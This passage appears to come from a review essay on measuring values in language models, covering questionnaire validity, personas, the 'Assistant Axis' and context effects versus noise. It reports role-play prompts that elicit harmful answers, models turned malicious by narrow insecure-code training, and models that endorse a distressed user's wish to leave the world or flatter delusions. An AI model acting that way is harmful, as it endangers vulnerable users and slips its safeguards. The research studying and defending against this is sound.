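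Training may strengthen the effect of the cues. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The share of variance explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original values items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten ones.

Personas also affected the two measures differently. The researchers told seven of the models that they were, for example, male or female, or left-wing or right-wing, and compared the shift in values with real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), similarity averaged 0.60 for the longer questionnaire and −0.03 for the everyday replies.

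That average hides a pattern in the everyday replies, where the similarity was 0.62 for the female persona and −0.59 for the male one. Men's and women's values differ from the average in opposite directions, so both personas seem to have moved the replies towards values more typical of women. The left-wing and right-wing personas, at 0.65 and −0.69, both seem to have moved them towards the left. The personas did change which replies were likely, but not always in the direction their descriptions would suggest.

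These findings are clear evidence that the two methods disagree, but weaker evidence about which one is right. The probability of a fixed reply depends on its style as well as its values, and Song and colleagues accept that their measure falls somewhere between a questionnaire and free writing. The measure's link with values is also weak in people. When the researchers scored the replies by people's ratings, the value tags explained 8% of the variance, compared with 2% expected by chance. Still, people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, so it was reasonable to expect some agreement between the methods in models.

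### Reproducible answers and response habits

Defenders of questionnaires can point out that models' answers are highly reproducible. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires, with 157 items in total, to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model completed the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese, and most models' item scores correlated highly between repetitions. The researchers also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort data into categories, on four of the five repetitions and used them to identify which model had produced the remaining one. The classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The best classifier trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones was right 78% of the time.

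Random answers could not identify their source this well. But the result shows only that the test is reliable. It does not establish the test's *validity*, the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics exam given in French to English pupils might rank them consistently from one sitting to the next, but largely by their French.

Shao and colleagues' prompt allowed a model to answer "N/A" if a statement had no stable equivalent for an AI. The classifiers could identify the model 67% to 78% of the time just from which items it had left unanswered, even though a skipped item expresses no value. The procedure also pushed models towards answering. After a refusal or an "N/A", the software asked again, up to five times in total, and kept the first valid answer. A model that declined four times and then chose 4 therefore appears in the data as a 4. Even so, 13% of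 the items stayed unanswered, from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Shao and colleagues don't claim that the models have human-like traits, and they call the validity of the questionnaires provisional.

A *response habit* is a consistent way of answering that does not depend on the value in question, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing whatever sounds most admirable. Suppose that differences between models' scores come from the value (variance V), a response habit (H) and error (E), all independent of each other. Reliability counts V and H alike as stable variance, but only V ties the scores to the value:

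correlation between score and value = √( V / (V + H + E) )

If V is 0.2, H is 0.6 and E is 0.2, the reliability is a respectable 0.8, but the score's correlation with the value is 0.45. Without error, the correlation would still be only 0.5.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs of such a habit across 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects including empathy, cognitive style and well-being. The single weighted combination of questionnaire scores that best captured the differences between models accounted for 47.1% of the variance. Models at one end of this dimension more readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end favoured socially desirable statements. When told to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items, and the items where disagreement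 shrank most were closely tied to this dimension. That makes sense if the models differ in how willing they are to claim experiences for themselves.

This explanation is incomplete. Human ratings of the items on six properties, including inner experience and social desirability, explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the shared dimension. The scoring may also exaggerate the dimension's importance, because Plisiecki and colleagues summarised each questionnaire by the main pattern of difference between models instead of using the usual scores. This makes a common pattern easier to find.

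A response habit, such as a lasting tendency to deny having feelings, can itself be a disposition that a model's developer may want to know about, but it is not the empathy or conscientiousness that the questionnaire is supposed to measure. To show that a score reflects a value, researchers need agreement between methods that do not encourage the same habits. Such agreement is patchy so far, as Song and colleagues' results show, but some exists. Their larger Qwen 2.5 model ranked its values similarly in questionnaires and everyday replies, and the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested usually named their highest-utility option when answering open-ended questions. Neither result would be likely if the format alone created the values. Khan and colleagues themselves warn against reading their work as proof that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid, and they allow that stability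 may hold in specific circumstances.

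## The case that context selects among several perspectives

Some researchers treat variation between contexts as part of what they want to measure, because a character to play or a reader to write for, unlike the number of points on a rating scale, can give a model a reason to value things differently. Language models learn from text by many authors who disagree about what matters. On this view, a trained model can reproduce many of those authors' outlooks, and the context determines which one it expresses. A *perspective* is a set of values that a model expresses together in one kind of context, such as the candour and impartiality of a fact-checker or the tact and gentleness of a hospice volunteer.

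If context selects among several perspectives, values that people tend to hold together should rise and fall together when the context changes, and the same combination should return when the context does. Random noise around a single set of values would not produce this pattern.

### Values after a joke, a jazz article or a line of code

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model is a superposition of perspectives, and objected to treating it as an individual with its own personality. The term comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle has no single state until someone measures it. Every prompt calls up some perspective, so there is no neutral way to question the model. Their main experiments used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the results describe an old model.

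The researchers used three questionnaires. One measures Schwartz's ten basic values, one measures six dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures, and one measures the Big Five personality traits. They asked each question separately, always took the model's most likely answer, and repeated everything with 50 random orders of the answer options. They then varied what surrounded the question in three ways:

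- a short conversation came first, in which another model played a human user and brought up chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke;
- the question appeared as a chat message, in a configuration file, or inside Python, C++ or LaTeX code;
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six music genres came first.

For each value, an analysis of variance tested whether average scores differed between contexts by more than the spread within each context would explain. Conversation topic and text format both had significant effects on all ten basic values and all six cultural dimensions. For instance, benevolence scores were lower when the question appeared in C++ code than in a chat message. The music paragraphs affected nine of the ten values and four of the six dimensions.

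The effects of conversation topic were real, but the measurements were noisy. Estimates of how much each topic raised a given value had an average correlation of only 0.42 between any two orders of the answer options, so a single order would have given a poor estimate of each topic's effect. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 50 orders would correlate with averages over another 50 at about 0.97.

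Kovač and colleagues also compared these shifts with changes in people, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest value in the human studies they reviewed was 0.53, for the rise in conformity between the ages of 20 and 28. The largest for GPT-3.5 was 5.86, for the difference in the value of power between chat and C++. These numbers are not comparable, for much the same reason as the spreads in Zhang and colleagues' study. The human standard deviation reflects differences between people, while the model's reflects the order of the options. A shift of half a point gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation across people is one point, but a d of 5 if the standard deviation across option orders is a tenth of a point.

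A fairer comparison correlates the ranking of the ten values in one setting with the ranking in another. Among the people followed from age 20 to 28, this correlation averaged 0.59. For GPT-3.5, it was at least 0.77 between music paragraphs, so the paragraphs changed the scores but mostly preserved the model's priorities. Between chat and C++ it was 0.05, which means the two rankings were almost unrelated.

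These results do not establish that the model has several perspectives. A paragraph about jazz is no reason to care less about achievement, and Kovač and colleagues chose these changes because they seemed irrelevant to values. The changes are therefore closer to variations in wording than to changes in context, and someone who thinks that the test creates the values could cite the same results. Each genre also had only one paragraph, so switching to another paragraph about jazz might have shifted the scores as much as switching genres did.

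Their experiments with characters fit the prediction better. As Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*, GPT-3.5 scored high on power and achievement and low on benevolence and universalism. As the wizard Gandalf it did the reverse, and as the pleasure-loving hobbit Pippin it also scored high on hedonism. In another experiment, the system prompt made the model an AI expert in one kind of music. The gospel and classical experts expressed more tradition, and the hip-hop expert more power and achievement. These combinations are recognisable, but the Tolkien results come from a single pass through the questionnaire, and both sets of results could also reflect knowledge of the books or of musical stereotypes.

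To measure how well a prompt can call up particular values, the researchers rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated:

controllability = average score on the targeted values − average score on the other values

GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 on Schwartz's values, while several older and smaller models among the 16 tested scored about zero. Training on text by many authors was evidently not enough to let a model switch values on request. Models trained with human feedback tended to score higher, but a high score may mean only that a model follows instructions well, since the prompts named the values to express.

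### Keeping a role from one conversation to the next

If a persona selects a perspective, changing the subject of conversation should not undo it. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 21 models from six families, all dating from early 2024 or before. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or 50 real people, chatted briefly about one of five topics, and then answered the questionnaire on Schwartz's values.

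The researchers measured two kinds of stability. *Rank-order stability* is whether differences between characters persist across contexts, for example whether Gandalf scores higher than Sauron on benevolence after a chess lesson as well as after a joke. *Ipsative stability* is whether one character, or the model with no role, keeps the same order of priorities, such as benevolence above tradition.

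Rank-order stability was low. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model, averaged a correlation of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B averaged 0.24 and 0.46. In the human studies, the correlation was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though years passed between measurements. Models' value priorities were much more stable without a role, with ipsative stability of 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the human studies. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were generally more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi.

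A low correlation between topics does not by itself show that the topic changed the values, because the conversations and the order of the answer options also varied at random. Interpreting it requires knowing how well two runs on the same topic correlate. If they correlated at only 0.5, dividing by that figure to correct for the noise would raise Mixtral's correlation from 0.43 to 0.86, which would mean that the topic hardly mattered. If they correlated at 0.9, the corrected figure would be 0.48, and the topic would matter a great deal.

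The effect of longer conversations is harder to attribute to noise. When Kovač and colleagues extended the conversations from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. Each character still had consistent priorities, but these became more similar across characters. The researchers suspect that training models to be assistants makes all their roles more alike.

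### Role play and the persona selection model

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested a general account of such behaviour, in which a model plays whichever character fits the text so far. A related view treats the model as a simulator of characters, which can be numerous and short-lived, and none of which is the model itself. Kovač and colleagues use "perspective" to mean something broader than a character. In their sense, a log file written by a machine has a perspective, as does software written by thousands of people, though neither has a single speaker.

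The simulator picture does not explain why a chatbot so regularly behaves like the same helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters by training to predict text, and that later training, called *post-training*, brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot is in effect talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that, under this proposal, post-training makes the assistant much more likely but does not remove the other characters.

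A simple probability model shows how this could work:

P(answer | context) = sum over personas of P(persona | context) × P(answer | persona, context)

The probability of each persona depends on how common it is after training and how well it fits the context:

P(persona | context) is proportional to P(persona) × P(context | persona)

Suppose that post-training gives the assistant a probability of 0.98 and an intimate confidant 0.02. A conversation then takes a turn that would be 100 times as likely with the confidant speaking as with the assistant speaking. The confidant's probability rises to (0.02 × 100) / (0.02 × 100 + 0.98) ≈ 0.67, so context can make the confidant the more likely speaker even though post-training made it rare.

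If the assistant would rate a painful truth 5 and the confidant would rate it 2, the average rating in this conversation is about 3, a rating neither would give. Repeated runs would produce a cluster of 5s and a larger cluster of 2s, whereas noise around one stable value would put most answers near the average. Clusters would be good evidence of selection, but their absence would be weaker evidence against it, because a model might blend two personas. The formula also doesn't specify what produces the probabilities, and a single *conditional rule*, a stable mapping from situations to expressed values, could produce the same ones.

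Beckmann and Butlin use the word "persona" only for a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that researchers can recognise when it recurs. Many characters that a model can play may not qualify. The assistant does, and they think an "evil" persona does too, because it appears without anyone asking for it. Researchers who trained models on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, found that the models became malicious on unrelated subjects. A small amount of training on code could hardly have taught a model malicious answers about politics or dinner guests, so Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the models could already give such answers and that the training made them more likely to do so.

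### Finding the assistant in a model's activations

If post-training favours one persona, a model's activations should differ between its default behaviour and other roles. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this difference in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A model processes text in successive layers. At each layer, its activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which works like the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers located 275 roles in this space, ranging from consultant to ghost:

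1. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role.
2. A language model discarded the answers that did not express the role and separated those that fully adopted it from those that still mentioned being an AI.
3. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one point for each role, or two if both kinds of answer were common enough.
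4. They found the assistant's point in the same way, using answers to the same questions with no role.

The *Assistant Axis* is the direction from the average of the fully adopted roles to the assistant:

axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the points for fully adopted roles

Such a difference exists by construction for any default. To find out whether it is important, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction of variation among the roles closely resembled the Assistant Axis. In all three models, it had evaluators and consultants at one end and bards or ghosts at the other, and the default assistant lay very near the first end. The roles' positions on it correlated at more than 0.92 between models.

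The axis also seems to predate the assistant, which fits the persona selection model. Lu and colleagues ran the version of Gemma without post-training on the same answers and found nearly identical main directions. When they pushed two models without post-training towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed sentences about themselves as therapists or consultants would. Post-training apparently built the assistant partly from helpful human characters in the training text.

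The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see which contexts move a model along the axis. Coding and writing tasks kept all three models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about the nature of AI moved them away from it. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on the current request than on its earlier position, which suggests that context selects a perspective more than it causes a slow, lasting change.

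One conversation illustrates the return that the perspectives view predicts. The user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen moved away from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but in half of the runs it now refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport.

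The researchers could also hold a model in place, a method they call *activation capping*. They first chose a minimum position τ on the axis. Whenever the activations h fell below it, the software moved them back:

h → h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h·v is the position of h along it. If the minimum is 3 and the current position is 1, the formula adds two units of v. If the position is 4, h stays the same. Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that use a role to get harmful answers. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

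Holding a model near the assistant thus makes it behave more like the assistant, but it is hard to tell from the axis which values replace the assistant's when the model moves away. Roles further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues leave it to future research to connect activations with detailed profiles of preferences and values.

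### How a political persona rearranges concepts

*The Assistant Axis* describes a persona as a position in a fixed space. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, investigated whether a persona also changes how concepts relate to each other within that space. They told models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. For comparison, they used an empty system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and they repeated the analysis of concepts on seven other models.

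They recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words under each prompt, using questions such as what a word brings to mind. They then built 33 axes for contrasts such as good versus bad and soft versus hard. Each axis is the difference in activations between two opposite words, averaged over ten such pairs. The cosine between two axes measures how closely the model associates the two contrasts. It is 1 if the axes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

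With an empty system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative was almost uncorrelated with its position between good and bad (r = 0.02). Words on the liberal side tended to lie on the good side with the liberal persona (r = 0.75), as did words on the conservative side with the conservative persona (r = 0.79). Less obvious associations also changed. The conservative persona linked hardness more closely with strength and goodness, and the liberal persona linked the collective with strength and success.

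These shifts are too regular for random error. For each of 528 pairs of axes, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the conservative persona's cosine from the liberal persona's. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between the eight models. The researchers then trained much simpler language models separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between those two sets of text correlated at 0.64 with the differences between the personas. A one-sentence instruction had changed the models' associations in roughly the way that liberal and conservative writing differ, as would be expected if one model contains many authors.

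The rearrangement also changed the effects of steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs. The team steered Llama along one axis, such as soft versus hard, and measured the effect on another, such as whether the model became more likely to associate words with good than with bad. They tested 1,056 combinations with 1,000 words each.

| Cosines used to predict spillover | Correlation with spillover, liberal persona | Correlation with spillover, conservative persona |
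|---|---|---|
| The same persona's | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| The helpful assistant's | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The opposite persona's | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Each persona's own associations predicted its spillover best, but the opposite persona's associations also predicted it fairly well, because much of the space stays the same across personas. The differences between the personas' cosines correlated at 0.69 with the differences in their spillover. The same push can therefore affect other judgements differently depending on the persona. However, an explicit political instruction is a more extreme context than the writing tasks Trhlik and colleagues used.

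### From different activations to different values

A persona can change a model's activations without giving it different values. The model may be representing what a conservative would say, or what its readers want to hear. A novelist who writes dialogue for a bigot has to keep in mind what the bigot admires and despises, and a recording of the novelist's brain might well reflect those attitudes.

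Kozlowski and colleagues took most of their measurements at the last position in the prompt, immediately before the answer, where such a prediction would be easiest to find. When they averaged over the whole prompt except the system prompt, the pattern of differences between axes was almost the same (r = 0.95) but about half as strong. The persona therefore affects more of the model's processing than the last step before the answer, though this doesn't show whether the model holds a value or imagines someone who does.

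Their results with probes have the same ambiguity. The team trained probes to recognise true statements and acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. They then applied the probes to disputed claims. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% with the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% with the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. The model may have adopted another moral view, or the probes may detect whether the current character would approve.

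The model's default judgements seem to limit what a persona instruction can change. Under the conservative persona, the probes remained accurate on uncontroversial statements, though the accuracy of one fell from 97% to 88%. They still classed many disputed conservative claims as untrue, and Llama rarely denied climate change when it answered as a conservative.

Beckmann and Butlin think the evidence suggests that a persona is more than a surface performance. They describe how Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that indicates how much it likes a task. For the default assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but for an evil persona it is high for phishing. If the model had its own preferences and the persona only filtered how it expressed them, activation for phishing should have stayed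 low. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the direction tracks what the current persona prefers. However, a model also needs to represent what an evil character would enjoy in order to play it convincingly, so a detailed simulation would give the same result.

They also point to studies in which steering a persona works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This suggests that a persona acts as an early switch, before the model has determined its answer. The results of Lu and colleagues fit this account less well, since capping worked best in layers about 70% to 90% of the way through the model. Even an early switch could activate a prediction about a character rather than a value.

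Behaviour that the instruction does not specify is a better test. In the 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues, characters could give up to ten coins to a beggar. Among the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence tended to give more, and those who scored higher on power tended to give less. But even for Mixtral, the correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3. The values a character professed were a poor guide to its other choices, and the mismatch was sharper for Song and colleagues' right-wing persona, which seemed to move everyday replies to the left.

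Some conversations in *The Assistant Axis* avoid this problem because nobody assigned the model a role. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama's activations moved away from the assistant end of the axis, and it endorsed the idea. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The activations clearly helped cause the advice, but they may have encoded a guess about what the user wanted to hear. Lu and colleagues attribute a similar case, in which Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, to flattery of the user's beliefs.

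An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the character and the audience independently. A model could play a conservative columnist who writes for liberal readers, and a liberal columnist who writes for conservative ones. If its judgements of disputed claims match the readers' politics, it is probably guessing what they expect. If they match the columnist's politics, the model could either hold the value or be simulating the columnist. Researchers could then ask the default assistant to predict what a conservative would say and compare its activations with those of the conservative persona. If the two matched closely, the persona's activations would not be evidence that the model holds the value.

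The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model will do in a familiar context. A model that acts on a reliable guess about what a villain would do is as dangerous in that context as one with a villain's values. But the two could behave differently when the audience changes or when they believe nobody will read their answers.

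## Are context shifts larger than the noise floor?

A context can reveal a different perspective only if it moves a model's answers further than rewording or rerunning the question does. An instruction to answer as Donald Trump clearly does. But people mostly give models ordinary tasks, such as writing an article, and the effects of those are harder to tell from noise.

### What noise and context each predict

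If a shift between two contexts is only sampling error, its direction will vary across repeated experiments, and it will shrink as researchers average over more runs. Wording effects are harder to recognise because one phrasing can push the answers the same way every time. They shrink only when researchers average over more phrasings.

| Check | Sampling error | Wording effect | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
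| Run the same prompts again | Direction varies | Direction stays | Direction stays |
| Average over more runs | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Average over more phrasings | Shrinks | Shrinks | Stays |
| Test other models | No agreement | Possible agreement | Likely agreement |

Models learn from much the same text, so an odd phrase could shift several of them in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a context effect than agreement between independent models would be. Disagreement doesn't rule out a context effect, because two models may respond differently to the same context.

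The noise floor for a difference between two contexts follows from the wording and sampling variances. With V phrasings in each context and R runs of each phrasing, noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of:

√( 2 · [ σ²(wording)/V + σ²(sampling)/(V·R) ] )

Noise in the difference between two contexts' mean scores exceeds about twice its standard error only 5% of the time, so twice the standard error is a reasonable noise floor. Suppose the wording variance is 0.24 and the sampling variance is 0.48. Running one phrasing 20 times in each context gives a floor of about 1.45 points, while running five phrasings four times each gives 0.76 with the same number of queries. In the first design, a significance test that considers only the differences between runs would put the floor at 0.44, so many wording effects would look like effects of context.

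### Country preferences in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues used a design much like the first one, with a single phrasing per context and many runs. Five models chose between pairs of countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were objective. The models answered the question either on its own or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They could write up to 768 tokens, or word fragments, before choosing. Each of the 105 pairs of countries appeared in both orders, 20 times per context. Including a second experiment on utilities, the models made over 1.2 million choices.

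For each model, trait and pair of contexts, a statistical test checked whether the choices differed by more than sampling variation. The difference was significant in 111 of 300 tests (37%), compared with about 5% expected by chance alone.

That test cannot distinguish context from wording, so the researchers ran controls on one model, Llama-3.3-70B from late 2024. Changing the context had a significant effect in 22 of 60 tests (37%), rewording the prompts in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature result is what chance would produce. Three or more significant results out of 30 would also occur by chance about one time in five, if the tests were independent. A more sensitive test of each country's rank detected an effect of wording in 8.9% of comparisons and an effect of context in 35.6%.

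These percentages do not measure how large the effects are, but the published rank correlations allow a rough estimate. For two rankings of n items without ties, Spearman's correlation ρ determines the average squared difference in rank:

average squared difference = (n² − 1)(1 − ρ) / 6

On the subjective traits, Llama's rankings under the original and reworded prompts correlated at 0.98 on average, while rankings from different contexts correlated at about 0.92. With 15 countries, these correlations imply average squared differences in a country's rank of roughly 0.75 between wordings and 2.8 between contexts. The first figure reflects wording and sampling, and the second reflects both of these plus context, so context accounts for about three quarters of the squared difference between contexts. This estimate is rough because it relies on only one paraphrase, but it puts the context effect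 well above the noise.

Not every context contributes equally. Trhlik and colleagues also measured how far each model favoured the Global North, by subtracting the average rank of the seven Northern countries from that of the eight Southern ones. These are Llama's results for the subjective traits, where a higher number means that the North did better:

| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
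| Bare question | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The vlog result stands out under both wordings. Results in the other four contexts span only about half a position, and rewording the bare question moved its result by 0.27. On this measure, the vlog effect clearly exceeds the noise, but the differences among the other contexts may not.

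The vlog effect also passes the other checks. It appeared at every temperature and when Llama had to answer without writing anything first. All five models favoured the South more in the vlog than on average, and all five favoured the North more when they answered the bare question. If the directions were random, all five models would agree on two or more of the five contexts only about 3% of the time. The models shifted in the same direction even though they disagreed about the countries overall, with three of the five (Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) favouring the South on subjective traits.

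### Significant shifts and large shifts

The second experiment used 50 of the outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money and a nuclear war. Rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both can be true because, by the formula above, a correlation of 0.96 over 50 outcomes still allows a typical movement of about four places, and each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

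The results for each model show why a share of significant tests is a poor measure of sensitivity to context:

| Model | Average rank shift between contexts | Significant shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 places | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 places | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.0 places | 29.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 places | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 places | 33.0% |

Outcomes moved about as far in the smaller Llama as in Claude. Trhlik and colleagues nonetheless call Claude the most context-sensitive model and the smaller Llama the least, and they suggest that sensitivity rises with capability. More of Claude's shifts were significant, probably because its choices were steadier, and less noise makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. When the country question appeared on its own, Claude chose the same country in both orders 92% of the time, against 79% for the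 smaller Llama.

Similarly, when the larger Llama had to choose countries without writing first, context effects became easier to detect but smaller on one measure. The number of significant effects rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, while the difference in Northern advantage between the bare question and the vlog fell from 2.01 to 0.97.

Outcomes about animals and human lives changed rank most, and world events least. Trhlik and colleagues attribute this to the weaker objective grounding of the first two. The spacing of the outcomes could also explain it. The 14 outcomes about human life consist of one death averted and one healthy year of life gained in each of seven regions, so many of them are nearly tied, and a small change in utility can reorder them. The world events range more widely, from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. The researchers acknowledge that the outcomes they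 selected are unevenly spaced in some domains.

Some shifts would still matter to anyone relying on the rankings. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts.

Pairs of contexts that included Reddit produced 39% larger rank shifts than other pairs, possibly because of how the prompts were worded. On Trhlik and colleagues' project page, the Reddit prompt asks for a post "arguing your position", whereas the others ask for a comparison, an analysis, an article or a script. The reworded version in the country experiment also told the model to make its case, so this control cannot separate the effect of writing for Reddit from the effect of an instruction to argue.

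Context can also account for a large share of the variance when the differences are very small. In the side experiment that scored free texts for emotions and personality, context and the choice of model each explained about 40% of the variance in average scores, and the remaining 20% came from models responding differently to the contexts. But the median difference between these averages and those of a fixed set of reference texts was only 0.3 percentage points.

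### How noise inflates exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates, the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes, in all five contexts. For each one, they divided the largest value by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, which suggests that a model's trade-offs can more than double from one context to another.

The ratio of the largest measurement to the smallest grows with noise, even when nothing else varies. Suppose the true exchange rate is the same in every context, but each measurement is typically off by 20%. The largest measurement will be about 1.25 times the smallest with two contexts and about 1.6 times with five, because more measurements give more chances of an extreme value. Noise alone would produce a ratio of 2.47 only if the typical error were nearly 50%. An error that large may be unlikely for utilities fitted to thousands of choices, but only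 repeated measurements in the same context could establish the noise floor. The appendices contain paraphrase tests for the country rankings but none for exchange rates.

The ratios also depend on how strongly the model favors "no change", the zero point in every context. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 4 and 2, a ratio of 2. If a context lowers "no change" by 2, the utilities become 6 and 4 and the ratio falls to 1.5, even though the gap between the two outcomes is the same. This matters in practice because Mistral strongly disfavored "no change" in the Reddit context. Ratios also become very large when one of the utilities is close to zero, which helps explain why the largest rate was over 150 times the smallest for 5% of Mistral's pairs.

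The result also depends on whether the model can write before it chooses. Qwen3-30B's median ratio was 2.33 when it could write first and 1.36 when it could not. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that writing in context amplifies an existing context effect. Writing could also add noise, since different runs produce different arguments. The rank shifts are better evidence for a context effect than the exchange rates, because the researchers at least tested the shifts against sampling error.

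### A change of tone as noise

Trhlik and colleagues varied the task and treated rewording as noise. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, counted more sources of variation as noise. They asked 12 models, most from 2024 or earlier, ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values.

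For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of ten runs of one prompt. The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average person". The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. The ratio had a median of 0.87 and exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%).

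A ratio above 1 means that one answer is too noisy to separate a model reliably from the others, but the model may still have a stable value. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the denominator would be close to zero and even slight noise would produce a large ratio. If the two sources of noise are independent, adding their standard deviations also overstates the combined noise, which is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum as a cautious upper bound.

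Whether tone counts as noise matters more. Suppose σ_culture is 1, σ_seed is 0.2, and σ_prompt combines a standard deviation of 0.8 between tones with one of 0.5 between descriptions of the respondent. Then σ_prompt is √(0.64 + 0.25) = 0.94, and the ratio is 0.2 + 0.94 = 1.14, which fails the test. If tone is treated as a context instead, the ratio for any one tone is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the same answers pass.

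Tone had a large effect on some models. It moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral tone, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Averaged over all the models, the friendly and combative tones both moved the answers towards self-expression and secular-rational values. Random error would be unlikely to produce this shared direction.

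However, the direction of the shifts does not fit a context effect very well either. Warmth and combativeness are nearly opposite traits, so if each gave the models a reason to answer differently, we would expect the answers under the two prompts to diverge on at least some questions. The models may instead be responding to something that both prompts have and the neutral one lacks, such as a stronger character or more instructions. A particular phrase in the tone prompts could also be responsible, since the ten descriptions of the respondent varied the identity rather than the tone. Testing several independently written versions of each tone would show whether the phrasing matters.

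Tone may also count as context for some of the ten questions and as wording for others. A warm tone is a reason to report more trust in others, but hardly a reason to find abortion more justifiable.

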